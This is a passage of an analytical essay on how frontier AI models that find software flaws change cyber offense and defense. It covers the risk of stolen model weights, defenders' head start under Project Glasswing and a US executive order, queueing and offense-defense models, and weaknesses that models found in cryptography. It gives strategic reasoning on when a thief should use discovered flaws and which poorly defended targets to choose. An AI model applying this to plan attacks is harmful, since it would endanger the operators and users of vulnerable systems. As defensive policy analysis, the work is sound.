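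They didn't model theft, but a theft on the first day would put the thief in the same position as an attacker under immediate release, and a theft on day 160 would take away little of the defenders' head start. The 168-day figure is shaky, however, because the abilities of each AI model came from a panel of five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1, and the calculation covered only two flaws at a time. Their better-supported finding is that some head start is better than none, which held in 80% to 95% of the random variations they tried for each new generation of model.

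The illustrative example also implies that an attacker who steals a model would find only slightly more flaws than one who waits for an equivalent. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from an AI policy think tank, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind American ones. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. If an attacker in the example waited seven months for an equally good model to become freely available, about 880 flaws would still be unfixed, and four months of searching would turn up about 430 of them, only 60 fewer than if it had stolen the model. Most of the advantage comes from having such a model at any time during the window. Theft adds a few months in which few other attackers have one, which may be worth a lot to a state with urgent targets but much less to one that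 can wait.

### When attackers and defenders both speed up

The example holds attackers constant until the thief arrives. Two related groups of researchers have built models in which security can get worse even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats each open flaw as a race between a patch and an exploit. As open flaws accumulate, defenders must spread limited staff more thinly, while attackers have more targets. Yun and colleagues found that speeding up both sides equally could still increase the rate of successful exploits. A backlog is therefore dangerous even if the attackers' share of the technology hasn't grown.

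*Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, an October paper by Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), added crowds of attackers. In its model, defenders discover each flaw after a random delay and queue it for patching. Attackers find it too, and every active attacker can draw in others, as happens when word of a useful flaw spreads. This is a branching process, a type of model also used for family trees and epidemics. Each attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves, so the crowd grows at the recruitment rate minus the departure rate.

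The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare patching capacity, meaning patches completed minus new flaws created. Cosandal and colleagues illustrated this by doubling the AI-assisted abilities of both sides.

| Rate per unit of time | Starting point | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
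| Growth of the attacking crowd | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defenders' discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| **Expected exploits per flaw** | **34** | **Unbounded** |

After the doubling, patching has plenty of spare capacity, but discovery has become the bottleneck. A few flaws stay hidden from defenders for so long, and attract so many attackers, that the average has no upper limit, even if attackers don't exploit every flaw endlessly.

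The result depends heavily on which rates AI is assumed to change. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the recruitment rate from 0.4 to 0.8 but kept 0.25 as the rate at which attackers exploit a flaw and leave. The crowd's growth rate therefore rose almost fourfold, while the defenders' discovery rate only doubled. If the exploit rate doubles as well, their formula gives about 6.6 exploits per flaw, well below the original 34. If every rate doubles, including the creation of new flaws, everything happens twice as fast and the average stays at 34. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite. Equal improvements can therefore make security worse, but the paper gives little reason to think they usually will.

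Anthropic reported that its partners were finding more flaws than people could patch. The defenders in the doubled case have the opposite problem, with patching capacity to spare but no way to find flaws quickly enough. Both problems could exist at once in different software. A well-staffed browser company may fix whatever it finds, while a neglected industrial product may have flaws that only attackers look for.

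For a stolen model, the least realistic part of the branching process is its crowd of attackers. A criminal market may spread a useful flaw widely, but an intelligence agency that has stolen a model would try to keep its discoveries secret. The process fits better if the thief leaks or sells the weights, because many attackers could then work on the same flaws at once.

### Why a thief would use the flaws early

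Finding 490 flaws is valuable only if the thief can use them before defenders fix them. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, studied when the owner of a cyber weapon should use it, given that using it may reveal it. Their "resource" is any means of exploiting a weakness in a particular target, and may consist of one or more zero-day exploits or even an insider. Three things determine the best time to use it:

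- **Stealth** (S) is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the owner uses it now.
- **Persistence** (P) is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the owner doesn't use it now.
- **Stakes** are how much the owner would gain by using it in the present situation. The owner knows today's stakes but only the likely range of future ones.

The best policy is to set a minimum level of stakes and use the resource whenever the situation reaches it. Let p be the chance of reaching that level in a given period, G the average gain when it happens, and w a discount for gains that come later. The value of the resource is then:

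V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrated this with an example in which the roll of a fair die sets each year's stakes. They set the discount at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. If persistence is only 10%, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes. The resource is then worth 3.66, compared with 1.09 if the owner holds out for a 6. At 80% persistence, the owner should wait for at least a 3, and at 100% for at least a 4. High stealth favors earlier use, because an owner who can use a resource repeatedly has less reason to save it.

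In 2014, owners could usually wait with little risk. Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other people rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, so persistence was close to 100%. They predicted that more searching for flaws would lower persistence, and that owners would then use their resources sooner and for smaller gains. They were thinking of the growing market for zero-days, but a model that speeds up everyone's search should have the same effect.

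In the illustrative pool of 1,000 flaws, the share of open flaws that will still be open a year later is about 90% before the model arrives. It falls to roughly 70% in the first year after the model arrives, because maintainers can fix only 300. Of the flaws open a year before the backlog clears, only about 3% will survive that last year. On Axelrod and Iliev's die, the thief should wait for at least a 3 before the model arrives and at least a 2 in the first year after, and should act on any roll in the last year. With the backlog, the thief has some time at the start of the window but very little near the end.

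A thief with 490 flaws, and a model that can find more, has another reason to act early, because they lose less when a victim discovers one than someone with only one flaw would. Axelrod and Iliev considered a single resource, whose loss leaves the owner with nothing.

Axelrod and Iliev's main historical case was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. It relied on four zero-day exploits, so it probably had low persistence, but it was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, since a delay to Iran's programme was worth most before Iran could build a bomb. Under their model, the best choice is to use such a weapon as soon as possible, and the attackers apparently did. By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev judged that China acted too early in 2010, when it cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan.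 The move was hard to disguise, and it prompted other countries to develop their own supplies, so China could not use the same threat again.

Some thieves would still prefer to wait. A state preparing for a possible war cares mostly about rare events with very high stakes, and in this model high stakes make waiting more worthwhile. It can't store perishable flaws until the war starts, but it could use them early to enter important networks and keep hidden access, which may survive after the owner installs the fix. This early use would cause no visible damage for years. Axelrod and Iliev warned defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times. Likewise, after a theft of weights, a lack of obvious attacks during the window would be weak evidence that the thief had failed to use it.

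## The case that defenders use up the flaws first

A thief who steals a model early gains little if defenders have already fixed the flaws it can find. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" after it fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found in Firefox.

### Mozilla's argument

According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, browser makers used to accept that they wouldn't remove every exploitable flaw. They tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to use them casually. Attackers still had the advantage, because they needed only one way in while defenders had to cover the whole program.

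Part of that advantage came from a gap between what machines and people could find. Mozilla relied heavily on fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program large amounts of unusual input to see whether it breaks, but fuzzing reaches some parts of a program better than others. Expert researchers could reason through the source code to find flaws that fuzzing missed, but they were scarce and the work was slow. This suited an attacker, who could spend months of expert time looking for a single flaw, while defenders would have needed the same effort for every part of the browser.

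Mozilla argues that models can now find the flaws that previously only people could find. Its team had seen no category or complexity of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. Once every flaw is easy to find, months of expert work no longer give an attacker flaws that defenders can't find too.

That would not help for long if each new model uncovered stranger flaws than the last. Mozilla doubts this will happen, because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mythos Preview found. Firefox's designers also divided it into modules so that people could reason about whether its code was correct, which makes the browser complex but "not arbitrarily complex". Mozilla concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders will soon be able to find them all.

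Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI does more of the programming, code may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws may then grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla therefore considers it essential to keep critical software comprehensible to people.

Mozilla's evidence supports some of these claims better than others. Mozilla can judge whether the model matches human researchers because it has years of their reports to compare with the model's findings, but it can't make that comparison for flaws that nobody has found yet. Calling the flaws "finite" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because any program has a finite number of flaws at a given moment, and that number may still be too large to work through. Firefox is a favourable case, since Mozilla controls the code and employs a security team. Mozilla told others that they might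 have to put all other work aside, which few software makers can do.

### Sparse or dense

Security researchers were arguing about whether repair uses up flaws long before AI could find them. In 2014, when Americans were debating whether the National Security Agency (NSA) should disclose the flaws it found or keep them for spying, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the answer depends on how common flaws are. If they are sparse, American and Chinese searchers will tend to find the same ones, so fixing what one side finds takes usable flaws away from the other, but it will have little effect if flaws are plentiful and the two sides mostly find different ones.

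Schneier thought that flaws were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

Dan Geer, head of information security at the technology investor In-Q-Tel, argued that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference. Geer (2014), in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet*, believed flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy the world's supply, by offering ten times any rival bid, and publish them all. Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat* objected that flaws might be more common than Geer thought and that Russian and Chinese sellers might refuse to deal. Geer also admitted that machine-written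 code might change the analysis in a direction nobody could yet predict, and Mozilla's footnote raises the same worry twelve years later.

The following year, *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposed settling the matter with a method biologists use to count frogs. Suppose they catch and mark 41 frogs, release them, and later catch 62, of which six have marks. The marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole pond, so the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or 424 frogs. For software, two teams would search the same program independently. The more their findings overlap, the fewer flaws the program probably has.

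The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are much easier to find than others, both teams will find those, the overlap will be large, and the estimate of the total will be too low. A high rediscovery rate is therefore good evidence that searchers are using up the easy flaws, but weaker evidence that few hard ones remain.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offered a third answer, that flaws are sparse in any one well-studied program but the world contains an enormous amount of code. With enough effort, defenders can secure Chrome or the encryption library OpenSSL, while repairs to random internet-connected gadgets hardly change the total number of flaws. On this view, Mozilla could be right about Firefox even if the worldwide total never shrinks. A secure Firefox would help a company against someone using a stolen model only if the rest of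 the company's network ran equally well-studied software.

The question of whether flaws run out came back when Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that researchers had already searched intensively. Some commentators took this as a sign that flaws never end, but MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos* drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if flaws were endless, the model should have found something like a thousand such flaws in OpenBSD. Finding one old flaw there and several hundred in Firefox is what one would expect if each flaw is slightly harder to find than the last. The reasoning is sensible, but one famous flaw doesn't show how many a model could find. In April 2026, Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* still listed how plentiful flaws are among the unknowns that would decide whether attackers or defenders come out ahead.

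### Why more searching may help attackers first

Even if defenders can eventually use up the flaws, attackers may do better at first. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares the problem to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is little use because an attacker can go around it. Doubling the defender's spending completes the wall, which far more than doubles the protection.

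In their model of cyberattacks, a system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender effort D, each measured by the number of flaws that side can expect to find. For efforts up to N, the attacker's expected number of zero-days is:

zero-days = A × (N − D) ÷ N

A is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of them that the defender has missed. If each side independently finds each of the N flaws with probability p, the formula becomes Np(1 − p).

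The middle column of the table applies this to 1,000 flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, which leaves out the backlog of flaws found but not yet fixed. The last column includes this backlog by assuming that defenders have fixed only half of the flaws they found by the time the attacker strikes.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they have fixed only half |
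|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 375 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 495 |
| 0.99 | About 10 | About 500 |

When both sides search very little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mainly gives the attacker more to use. Once each side finds over half of the flaws, the defender has also found most of those the attacker finds, and more searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A better search tool has the same effect as more effort, so they thought automated discovery could plausibly favour attack at first and defence later. The defenders' advantage would become decisive if they could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than programmers added new ones.

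The last column has no such turning point. If defenders fix a share r of their findings in time, the attacker has Np(1 − rp) usable flaws, and this number falls at high levels of searching only if r is more than a half. If defenders fix half or less, better models on both sides keep helping the attacker, however thorough the search becomes. Mozilla's optimism therefore depends on how quickly it can repair Firefox as well as on how well the model can search it.

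Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that nobody adds new flaws, that the two sides' findings are uncorrelated, and that findings grow in proportion to effort. The pattern held when they allowed for diminishing returns, and correlated findings favoured the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) objects that the result helps a company only if the company invests in defence, and that an attacker who spends something will beat a defender who spends nothing.

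### A thief with a better model

The symmetry also breaks if a thief has a better model than the defenders. This could happen if the thief steals an unreleased model, or attacks a company limited to an older public one. If the attacker finds each of N flaws with probability a, and the defender independently finds and fixes each with probability d, the attacker has on average N × a × (1 − d) usable flaws. The table again assumes 1,000 flaws and independent searches.

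| Share that defenders find and fix | Attacker without the stolen model, who finds 10% | Thief with the model, who finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 810 |
| 50% | 50 | 450 |
| 90% | 10 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 9 |

The stolen model always multiplies the attacker's supply of flaws by nine, but this adds 720 flaws in the top row of the table and only eight in the bottom one. Both this case and the case for a window therefore imply that a late thief gains little. They differ on which row defenders will have reached when someone first steals the model. For there to be no window, defenders must be quick as well as thorough, getting near the bottom row before the first theft.

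In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin argues that defenders are already fairly far along in finding the flaws in some software. In the past, Chauvin writes, sampling was sparse: attackers and defenders each searched a small part of the world's code, and their searches rarely overlapped. AI allows dense sampling, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers have no zero-days left. Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If that is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code.

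Chauvin's reasons are that nobody had looked for flaws in most of this code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right lines. The exceptions include flaws that depend on the exact timing of events and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Chauvin is least sure how many protocol weaknesses remain. The estimate is Chauvin's best guess and covers only code that the model reviewed.

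If there were 1,000 severe flaws and defenders had fixed every one they found, Chauvin's range would leave 200 to 300 for a thief with a perfect model. But most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still open in November. Chauvin expects defenders to win in the end, but also expects slow updates to make 2026 and 2027 rough for users, which is close to the case for a temporary window.

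### Restricted release as a head start

If defenders can use up the flaws, a developer should give them its model before attackers get an equally good one. This was the idea behind Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a chosen group, saying it was giving defenders "a head start."

The outside launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised to cover up to $100 million of the participants' usage costs and to give another $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. Participants use the model through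 Anthropic's service or one of three cloud platforms, so they don't get a copy of the weights.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors largely missing from the first group. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* names the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, NATO, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the participants.

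The general public, ordinary customers, most independent researchers and any organisation that could not meet Anthropic's security requirements were still excluded, though the June announcement did not exclude any countries by name. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

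Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that fifty companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. One private company was also deciding which critical systems to defend first. A thief could use those choices to judge where flaws are likely to remain. A browser company inside the programme might be near the bottom of the table above while a maker of hospital scanners outside the programme is still at the top.

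### The US order on early access

The US government adopted a version of the same policy on the day of the June expansion. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides using classified tests. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with the government to choose those partners.

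In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports described them as a period before public release. Earlier drafts provided for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order sets no length for the partners' head start, and it rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

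In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, maintainers who can fix 300 a year would fix only about 25 in thirty days. Even the 168-day head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview would allow only about 138 repairs. Thirty days is more useful for finding the worst flaws and protecting the government's own systems.

Other parts of the order may do more to use up flaws. It directs the Treasury to work with industry to form a clearinghouse that coordinates searches, checks findings and decides which repairs come first. It also asks the Department of Homeland Security to help get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which a list of large technology companies leaves out.

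The policy assumes that whoever gets early access will report the flaws they find, but the NSA also breaks into foreign systems. The Next Web cited a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt Mythos for its operations, possibly including attacks. Schneier wrote in 2014 that the NSA disclosed most of the flaws it found but kept some secret when it believed nobody else could find them. That belief is hard to justify when an AI model found the flaw, because a thief with the same model could find it too.

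The White House announced another AI order and an accord with industry on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it did, defenders abroad would start later, although much of the software they maintain also runs in the United States.

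### What happens to the head start after a theft

A theft moves one attacker from the middle column of the table above to the last, while defenders stay in the row they have reached. If defenders have fixed half of the flaws, the attacker's supply rises from 50 to 450. The US government has begun to treat model theft as a security problem. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 White House memo directed agencies to guard leading models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

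After a theft, the developer still has the model, so the developer and its partners can run it on the software the thief is likely to attack and look for the same flaws. They need to find only the flaws that this model can find, because the thief would need other methods to find the rest.

Suppose one search with the model finds each of 1,000 reachable flaws with probability 0.5, and repeated searches are independent. After three searches, defenders would have found about 875. A thief who also searched three times would find about 109 of the 125 they missed. If defenders searched seven times, the thief's three searches would find about seven flaws that they had missed.

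The searches may overlap more than this. Chauvin suspects that attackers and defenders who use the same model on the same code would find many of the same flaws. In the extreme case where a model always finds the same flaws, a thief with an equal model would find nothing that defenders had missed. Overlap gives much less protection against a better model. If defenders find 500 flaws and the thief finds the same 500 plus 400 more, the thief has 400 to use, compared with 450 if the searches were independent. The reply therefore works only if defenders can use the stolen model or a better one. They should eventually have a better one, because the stolen copy will fall behind the developer's newer models.

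Vendors have another advantage with commercial software, because they have the source code and the thief may have only the finished program. Schneier expects models to become good enough to find flaws without the source, so this advantage may not last.

The developer also has to notice the theft. If it doesn't, defenders may still run the model as part of their normal work, but they have no reason to hurry or to search the thief's likely targets first. Even if they are warned, defenders have to fix what they find, while the thief needs only a few flaws that work.

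A thief can also choose where to search. Chauvin notes that attackers who use fuzzing already concentrate on code that defenders haven't fuzzed, sometimes using public reports on which parts of open-source programs the defenders' tools have covered. Someone with a stolen model could likewise avoid browsers and target products that no partner has examined.

Some of those products are also very hard to patch. In April 2026, Schneier and Raghavan predicted in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* that defenders would probably win eventually, especially on phones, browsers and major internet services. They were less hopeful about cars, electrical transformers and old banking and airline systems, and thought there might be "a few years of constant hacks" first. The owner of an electrical transformer could run the same model that was stolen on the transformer's software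 to learn which flaws a thief will find, but if nobody can install a fix, the owner can only restrict what can connect to it.

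## The case that flaws never run out

Defenders who fix every flaw their model can find will still have more to fix later. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and a stronger model may find old ones that its predecessor missed. If either source produces enough flaws, someone who steals a model years after the threshold could gain as much as an early thief.

### New code, new flaws

In Faghani's model of discovery and repair, the pool of undiscovered flaws empties only if programmers stop adding to it. Otherwise it settles at the level where searchers find flaws as fast as programmers add them. If nobody retires any code, that level is:

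undiscovered flaws = flaws added per year ÷ yearly rate of discovery

In the earlier example, this leaves 1,000 flaws with ordinary searching, 50 with the 20-fold model and 10 with a 100-fold model. In all three cases, searchers end up finding 100 flaws a year, because in the long run they can't find more than programmers write.

Those 100 flaws also take time to fix. If the average flaw stays open for six months after discovery, about 50 known flaws will be open at any moment, even if maintainers keep up. A late thief with the 20-fold model would then have about 100 open flaws to look for instead of 50, and faster discovery would not reduce the half that are waiting for a fix.

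AI tools could also raise the rate at which programmers add flaws. If that rate doubled to 200 a year, maintainers who can fix 300 a year would need nine years to clear the backlog, up from 4.75. If programmers added 300 a year, about 1,000 flaws would stay open indefinitely, and defenders would know of about 850 of them.

In April 2026, Schneier wrote that the software AI produces on demand "is generally filled with vulnerabilities", partly because models write insecure code and partly because the people prompting them don't understand security. Schneier cited OpenClaw, an AI agent program, as an example, but gave no counts and added that models are getting better at writing secure code. They have improved a lot since April, so the judgement may already be out of date. But the number of new flaws also depends on how much code the models write. A model that introduced half as many flaws per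 line as a human programmer, but wrote ten times as many lines, would introduce five times as many flaws overall.

Many of those flaws would be worth little to a thief. Schneier points out that software made for one person or office is hard for outsiders to get and study, and someone may delete it before an attacker sees it. A flaw in such a program also exposes only its few users. The exceptions are programs that stay on a network for years, or that people upload to shared libraries where attackers can download them.

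Repairs can add flaws, since a patch is new code. In December 2021 the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used logging library, had to issue a second fix within days because the first was incomplete. If one repair in ten introduced a new flaw, the long-run flow in the example would rise only from 100 to about 111 a year. The effect is larger while maintainers are working at full capacity, and the backlog would take about 5.5 years to clear. Schneier doubts that models will patch flaws as easily as they find them, because a good patch requires broader testing and a better understanding of the program. Shorter disclosure deadlines leave less time for that testing.

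### What a stronger model finds in old code

Firefox is the best-known case of a new model finding flaws where an older one had already searched. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity, and that Mythos Preview then found the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity.

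Nobody ran the two models under the same conditions, so the twelvefold increase may not be due entirely to a better model. For the later search, Mozilla had built a system that generated tests, ran many searches in parallel and removed duplicates. Opus 4.6 might have found many of the 271 flaws with the same support and more time.

Some of the recent finds may also have little to do with better models. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay by a former professional exploit developer, argues that a shortage of expert attention protected most software. Experts studied browsers because a browser exploit brought money and status, and they ignored routers, printers and hospital systems. A model that merely matched those experts would find plenty of flaws in those neglected systems, but once defenders had fixed them, the next model would not necessarily find more. But the essay also reports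 that some researchers ran AI agents on programs they had already examined and found serious flaws they had missed.

### The exponential cost of the next flaw

The most careful answer to how many flaws remain after a thorough search comes from research on fuzzing, the automated testing that Mozilla relied on before AI models. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how the number of flaws found grows with the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, for a total of more than four years of processor time.

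They found that a tester needs twice as many machines to find the same flaws twice as fast. But to find additional flaws in the same time, the tester has to multiply the number of machines for each new flaw, perhaps doubling it every time. In one test on 25 programs with known flaws, a straight line relating extra flaws to the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation.

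Suppose, for example, that one flaw turns up about once in every million inputs, a second once in two million, a third once in four million, and so on. A tester who doubles the number of inputs can expect to find roughly one more flaw, and will hit the easier ones about twice as many times.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the recorded times from ordinary fuzzing runs, so a flaw found after eight hours on one machine counted as found after one hour on eight. This assumes the machines coordinate perfectly, so finding extra flaws would take more computing power in practice.

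They illustrated the result with Google, which had used more than 25,000 machines to find about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in other projects. Suppose those machines find nothing new for a month, and Google then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines would find at most five more.

This result gives some support to both sides. The fuzzer never quite runs out of flaws, but a defender who has searched hard and fixed what it found leaves very little for an attacker with the same tool. If the same holds for a stolen model, a thief would gain little by searching code that the developer's partners have already searched and fixed, unless the thief has vastly more computing power.

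The result holds for "the same non-deterministic fuzzer", meaning one fixed tool that makes random choices. It may carry over to models that reason about code, because repeated runs of one model are somewhat similar to repeated runs of such a tool. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search each program many times, starting from a different file each time so that it took different routes through the code. Anthropic's team confirmed 500 high-severity flaws with that model. As such runs accumulate, they should also start to find mostly flaws that earlier runs have found.

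A new model, however, is a different tool, and may easily find flaws that were very unlikely to turn up before. Suppose a flaw appears only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value. Random inputs would hit that value about once in 18 billion billion tries, but a model that reads the code can find it there. Changing tools may help even when neither is better overall. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* suggests that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one running for a year.

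Returns most likely diminish quickly within one generation of models and recover, at least partly, with the next. Someone could test this by running two models on the same version of a program, repeatedly doubling the computing budget, and counting the new flaws at each step. The Firefox figures can't replace that experiment, because the amount of searching and the supporting software changed along with the model.

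### When no small patch will do

Most flaws disappear once someone fixes the code and users install the fix. A weakness in an encryption method is harder to remove, because a program can follow the method exactly and still be insecure. Everyone has to move to a different method, and a sender can't switch until the receiver supports the new one.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and had told the US government before the announcement.

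They did not name the affected methods or explain how they found the weaknesses. Neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the findings only weaken those methods or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). The NSA and two other US agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not say whether an attack requires a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

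Outside experts have tried to infer more from the NSA's advice to operators of sensitive networks. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) disagrees with Filippo Valsorda, another security expert, about what the advice implies. Valsorda noticed that it still permits RSA and a larger elliptic curve in some roles, and concluded that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst replies that the NSA was already recommending the larger curve and long RSA keys in 2025, so the same choices would appear with or without a new attack. Judging by the published wording, Hurst's caution seems right.

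Replacing these methods will take years. In October 2026, before the announcement, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the US standards agency's plan for moving away from methods that a quantum computer could break. The move covers network protocols, software libraries, hardware and the systems that issue digital certificates. The plan sets federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 and disallows the old methods only after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems by mid-2027, but Hurst notes that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep equipment running for decades.

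Migration also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. In an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. If a thief used a stolen model to rediscover a weakness that breaks such encryption, old recordings could still be decrypted after every system had switched. But the thief would gain nothing practical if the weakness left the attack slightly easier but still infeasible, and the public can't yet tell which is the case.

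The December findings are good evidence that models can find weaknesses in places experts had examined for decades, but poor evidence that the supply is endless, because the internet depends on a fairly small number of encryption methods. A weakness in one of those methods creates a single very long window rather than a stream of new ones.

The replacements could have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The discovery came at a good time because no production system was affected. Hurst concludes that organisations should be able to change methods again without an outage, which would shorten the next window even if nobody can prevent it.

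### Ways to cut off the supply

Besides finding flaws one at a time, defenders can change how people write software so that whole types of flaw become impossible. A memory-safe language, for example, stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. If the programmer in the invented case had written the image library in such a language, an oversized image would have caused an error instead of overwriting other data, and no later model, however strong, could have used the missing length check to take control of the computer.

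*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* reports that the industry accepts the case for memory-safe software but is moving to it slowly. Many serious flaws also have nothing to do with memory, so a memory-safe language would not prevent them. Carlini's searches found one in Ghost, a program for publishing websites, that let attackers insert their own commands into its database queries.

Formal verification goes further. A programmer specifies precisely what a program must and must not do, then proves mathematically that the code complies. This can rule out flaws of any depth, but only those the specification covers. A proof that a program implements an encryption method correctly would not have revealed that the method itself was weak.

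*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) also discusses a theoretical limit, based on the halting problem. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and the same reasoning rules out a universal test for security flaws. Programmers can still prove properties of particular programs, especially those written with a proof in mind. Proofs have historically been too expensive for most software, but models that are good at mathematics could make them much cheaper.

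Scanning code before release is easier to adopt. If developers caught 90% of new flaws this way, programmers in the example would release only 10 a year, and the 20-fold model would leave about five undiscovered. Schneier expects such scanning to become a normal part of development and to leave new code with no easily found flaws. But which flaws are easy to find depends on the model, so code that passes this year's scan may still contain flaws that next year's model can find.

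Retiring old code removes flaws that nobody has found, which helps most where nobody is searching. In the example, if owners retired enough old software each year to remove a tenth of the undiscovered flaws, the 1,000 left by ordinary searching would fall to 500, while the 50 left by the 20-fold model would fall only to about 48. But the software that is searched least is often the hardest to replace. Schneier notes that many connected devices have no security team behind them and that some can't accept updates.

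### A window with every generation

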